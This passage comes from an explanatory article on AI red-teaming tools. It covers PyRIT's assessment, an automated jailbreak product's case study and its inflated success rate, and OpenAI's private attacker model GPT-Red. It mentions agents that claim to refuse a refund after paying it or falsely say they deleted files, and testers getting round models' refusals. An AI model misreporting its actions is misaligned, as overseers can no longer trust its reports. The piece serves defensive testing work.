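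The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a more recent assessment by an industry group, found that PyRIT worked well for sending attacks, holding long hostile conversations, grading replies and keeping records. Its main weakness was that it could grade only what an agent wrote, not what the agent did. If the railway company's assistant replied "I can't issue refunds" after already paying one, PyRIT would grade only the refusal. It could also count an attack as successful when an agent falsely claimed to have deleted files. PyRIT could not track an agent's internal state or test several agents working together without extra software.

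The Alliance puts PyRIT's coverage at over 95% for core red-teaming, 80% for testing agents through prompts, and 40% for checking what agents do. These figures are better read as overall judgements than as measurements. The assessment came out on 15 June 2026, before PyRIT 1.0. It criticises the toolkit for connecting directly to few targets besides those of Azure and OpenAI, but the current version supports many more. RAMPART fills part of the larger gap, in checking what agents do, because it can check tool calls and side effects, although engineers must write the adapter that reports them.

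In a case study, Dheekonda and colleagues tested their own product on Llama Scout, a 2025 model from Meta. They used three kinds of automated attack to try to get the model to carry out 68 harmful goals, such as writing a phishing email. The product carried out 674 attacks in about three hours, and each attack could include many attempts. They reported a success rate of about 85%.

That figure matches the 573 attacks that the product recorded as "findings". But the same results list only 401 of the 674 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks, with 20 partial successes and 253 refusals. There are 152 more findings than full and partial successes combined, and the product rated the same number of findings as low in severity. The 85% therefore appears to include 152 refusals. Without them, the success rate would be 62.5%.

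Even this lower rate is per attack, not per attempt. The product made 7,727 attempts, or about 11 for each attack. The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the responses, so it may have made grading mistakes that favoured its own approach.

The case study also does not establish the speedup in the paper's subtitle, "From Weeks to Hours", because the researchers timed their own product but did not have experts test the same model with other tools. They acknowledge that they haven't compared the product's choice of attacks with an expert's. Dheekonda had earlier helped write the paper that introduced PyRIT, so the complaint that such toolkits take weeks of work is based on experience, but it is also made by someone selling an alternative.

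### What companies keep to themselves

None of the tools offered to developers includes GPT-Red, OpenAI's strongest known attacker. Developers benefit from it indirectly, because OpenAI uses its attacks to train the models they build on. The argument for keeping it private is that criminals with a copy could easily attack products that still run on older models.

But GPT-Red's training protects only the model, not the whole application. The railway company can't use GPT-Red to test its own mix of emails, instructions and refund tools for weaknesses, and independent researchers can't use it to check OpenAI's published success rates. Criminals can already download free toolkits and combine them with open models. Honest testers sometimes have a harder time because many established models refuse to write attacks, and the Cloud Security Alliance notes that testers must keep finding ways around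 those refusals.

The harm that releasing GPT-Red would do depends on how much better it is than publicly available attackers. OpenAI's results suggest that it is much better at prompt injection. This makes it more dangerous if misused, but also more valuable to developers testing their defences.

Microsoft lets customers use its own attacker model for scans but keeps it inside Foundry, where, as Fox explains, they can't use it for anything else. For cloud scans, Microsoft also removes the hostile prompts from the results so that staff don't have to read disturbing material. This makes failures harder to reproduce and fix, and practitioners have specifically asked for complete, repeatable attacks.

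OpenAI could offer GPT-Red as a similar service without giving anyone a copy. The company would first have to make sure that each customer owned the application they wanted to test, because otherwise a customer could use the service to attack someone else's application.
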